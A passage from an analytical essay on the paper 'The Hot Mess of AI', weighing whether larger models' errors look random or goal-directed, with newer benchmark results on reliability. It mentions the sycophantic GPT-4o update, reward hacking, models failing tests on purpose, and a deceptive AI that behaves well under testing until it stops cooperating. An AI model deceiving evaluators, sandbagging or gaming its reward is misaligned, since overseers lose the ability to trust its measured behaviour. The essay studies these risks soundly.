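|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 25 | 4 | 64% | 39% |
| Medium | 23 | 2 | 80% | 31% |
| Large | 22.1 | 0.5 | 96% | 5% |

Each model behaves identically in the last two columns. As models get larger, their errors look increasingly like random accidents if the makers want 22 degrees, but increasingly like the skilled pursuit of a wrong goal if the makers wanted 20 and rewarded 22 by mistake. A study of well-specified tasks can produce only the first of these columns, so we can't use its trend to predict what would happen after a specification error.

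In both the flattering update to GPT-4o and OpenAI's reversed reward, the model was trained toward a target that differed from what its makers wanted. Nothing in *The Hot Mess of AI* suggests that a larger model would have recovered from either mistake. In a blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues advise worrying relatively more about reward hacking and badly specified goals. Their results are mainly evidence against a different fear, that a model trained on a good objective will consistently pursue some other one.

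A shrinking gap between a model's behaviour and its objective is reassuring for situations like those in training, but it doesn't show what the model will do when two goals that matched in training require different actions. The CoinRun agent, for example, followed its correctly specified reward almost exactly until the coin moved.

The researchers also suggest expecting inconsistency in long tasks because random errors build up unless something corrects them. But a steady push in one direction builds up even faster. Suppose each step of a task adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1 unit, plus a steady push of 0.1 units. After *n* steps, the variance is *n* and the bias² is 0.01*n*². Variance makes up 91% of the squared error after 10 steps, half after 100 and only 1% after 10,000. MCAS is a real example of a small push that became overwhelming through repetition. Hägele and colleagues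 found the opposite trend, which fits their belief that their tasks contained no such push.

### The dispute over the word "incoherence"

AI safety researchers strongly criticized the paper in online discussions, and much of the criticism concerned the name of its measure. In ordinary language, an incoherent person can't hold a plan together, but error-incoherence only describes how a model's mistakes vary between tries. It is also unrelated to the coherence scores in the fine-tuning studies, which measured whether a single answer made sense.

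One critic objected that a model can be consistently wrong because it lacks an ability, which is very different from having a wrong goal. For example, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as extremely coherent. One of the authors accepted this example but found the broader distinction confusing, since a lack of ability can also make a model tend to behave in a certain way.

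Error-incoherence can't distinguish a broken system from a redirected one, because either can produce bias. A network that always fails a hard test because it can't program has an error-incoherence of 0, and so does one that always fails it on purpose. To tell them apart, researchers need other evidence, such as whether a little retraining or a change of instructions brings the skill back.

The same critic argued that the amount of error matters more than how it divides into bias and variance. A superintelligent AI with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence of at least 99.9%, yet it would almost never fail at what it was trying to do, so the critic thought it absurd to call such an AI a hot mess. The author replied that this would still be a much better position to be in, because any unintended goal would differ between copies of the AI and from one moment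 to the next.

That reply has some force if we measure error against the target the makers really want. A tiny error then means the AI nearly always does what they want, and its rare failures don't form a plan. A tiny error is not reassuring if the makers measured it against a flawed target, and the author made an exception for that case.

The critic also thought that the paper had ruled out deceptive AI from the start. The author answered that such an AI would show up as bias, since it would consistently achieve an outcome that nobody wanted. But the bias would show up only if someone measured the AI while it was achieving that outcome. An AI that behaves well during tests, as in Yudkowsky's childhood scenario, would make only ordinary random mistakes on them, so its error-incoherence would be high until it stopped cooperating.

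Another participant noted that varied behaviour can be a sign of skill. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random, so a perfect player's moves vary. A measure that compared those moves with one "right" move would count the variation as error.

### Whether training produces steady aims

Hägele and colleagues also make a more theoretical argument. They describe language models as dynamical systems, which move from one state to the next according to fixed rules. Only an extremely small share of all possible dynamical systems steadily pursue a goal, so the researchers argue that developers shouldn't expect to produce one that does without considerable effort.

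The critic replied that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, and developers have built plenty of those. Training doesn't pick a system at random, so the number of possible systems, like Yudkowsky's count of possible concepts, is weak evidence of where training will end up. The author agreed that every interesting property takes work, and said this was the point.

Developers are doing that work, since they want agents that can complete projects lasting days or weeks. The author answered that developers try to reduce the total number of mistakes, without particularly pushing the remaining ones to be random or consistent. That seems fair, but it leaves open which kind will remain.

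Some readers defended the study's basic idea. They argued that a model with very general skills and a wrong goal should use those skills to pursue the goal every time, because acting at random would usually serve it worse. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence that a model doesn't have both. One of these readers called the evidence extremely weak about much more capable AI, which is reasonable given the models and tasks involved.

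The authors changed some of their wording in response. One of them said the blog post was written much more hastily than the paper, apologised for it, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. The post now uses the term "error incoherence" and describes its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent. It calls the results "a piece of evidence" that future failures may look like industrial accidents, whereas the earlier version said they "are evidence".

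Another reader proposed separating the causes of inconsistent failures. An agent may lose track of its instructions during a long task, fail to look up something it needed, or weigh the relevant facts badly. Researchers could repeat the instructions just before the agent decides, or give it an explicit way to ask for information. If the failure then disappears, the agent probably had the right aim but lost track of it, while a failure that persists makes a wrong aim more likely. The reader expected lost instructions to explain most cases but offered no results.

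### Newer evidence on reliability

Current models still do not reliably do everything they are capable of. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four. Each group has one original question and three versions with different wording, objects or layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

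The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. The highest score on this stricter test was 92.4%, which Faisal attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

A small error rate adds up quickly when every answer in a series must be right. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time.

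These failures are mostly on tasks the models can sometimes do. When one success in several tries was enough, the five best models scored 100%. The least reliable model scored about 99% under that rule, but only 18.6% when it had to be consistent. Many of its abilities were therefore present but unreliable.

The exam probably makes models look less reliable than they are on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also looked for questions on which a failure would seem absurd.

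The scores also don't measure how much of the error was random, because a model loses its mark for consistency whether it miscounts the mugs the same way every time or gives a different number each time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text. Misreading a picture is a failure of skill, even if the model misreads it the same way every time.

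Models can be more consistent than people on questions about values. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares how often people and models keep the same answer when someone rewords a question. People did so about 85% of the time, a model called Scout about 90%, and eight other models 100%. It is hard to call those eight models incoherent, but these were stated opinions, so the result doesn't show that the models would act on them.

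Other changes to a question had a different effect. In a survey question about interest in politics, reversing the order of the options reduced the share of people choosing one answer by 4.4 percentage points. The reversal barely affected an OpenAI model, but it reduced the share for a Mistral model by 10.6 points. Researchers who tested only one kind of change could have judged the same model to be steadier or more erratic than it was.

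Scout also shows that repeating an answer is different from having coherent views. When asked a personality question again in identical words, it gave the same answer more often than people did, but it also agreed more often than people did with pairs of statements that contradict each other. Error-incoherence measures only whether answers repeat, while steady pursuit of a goal also requires coherent views.
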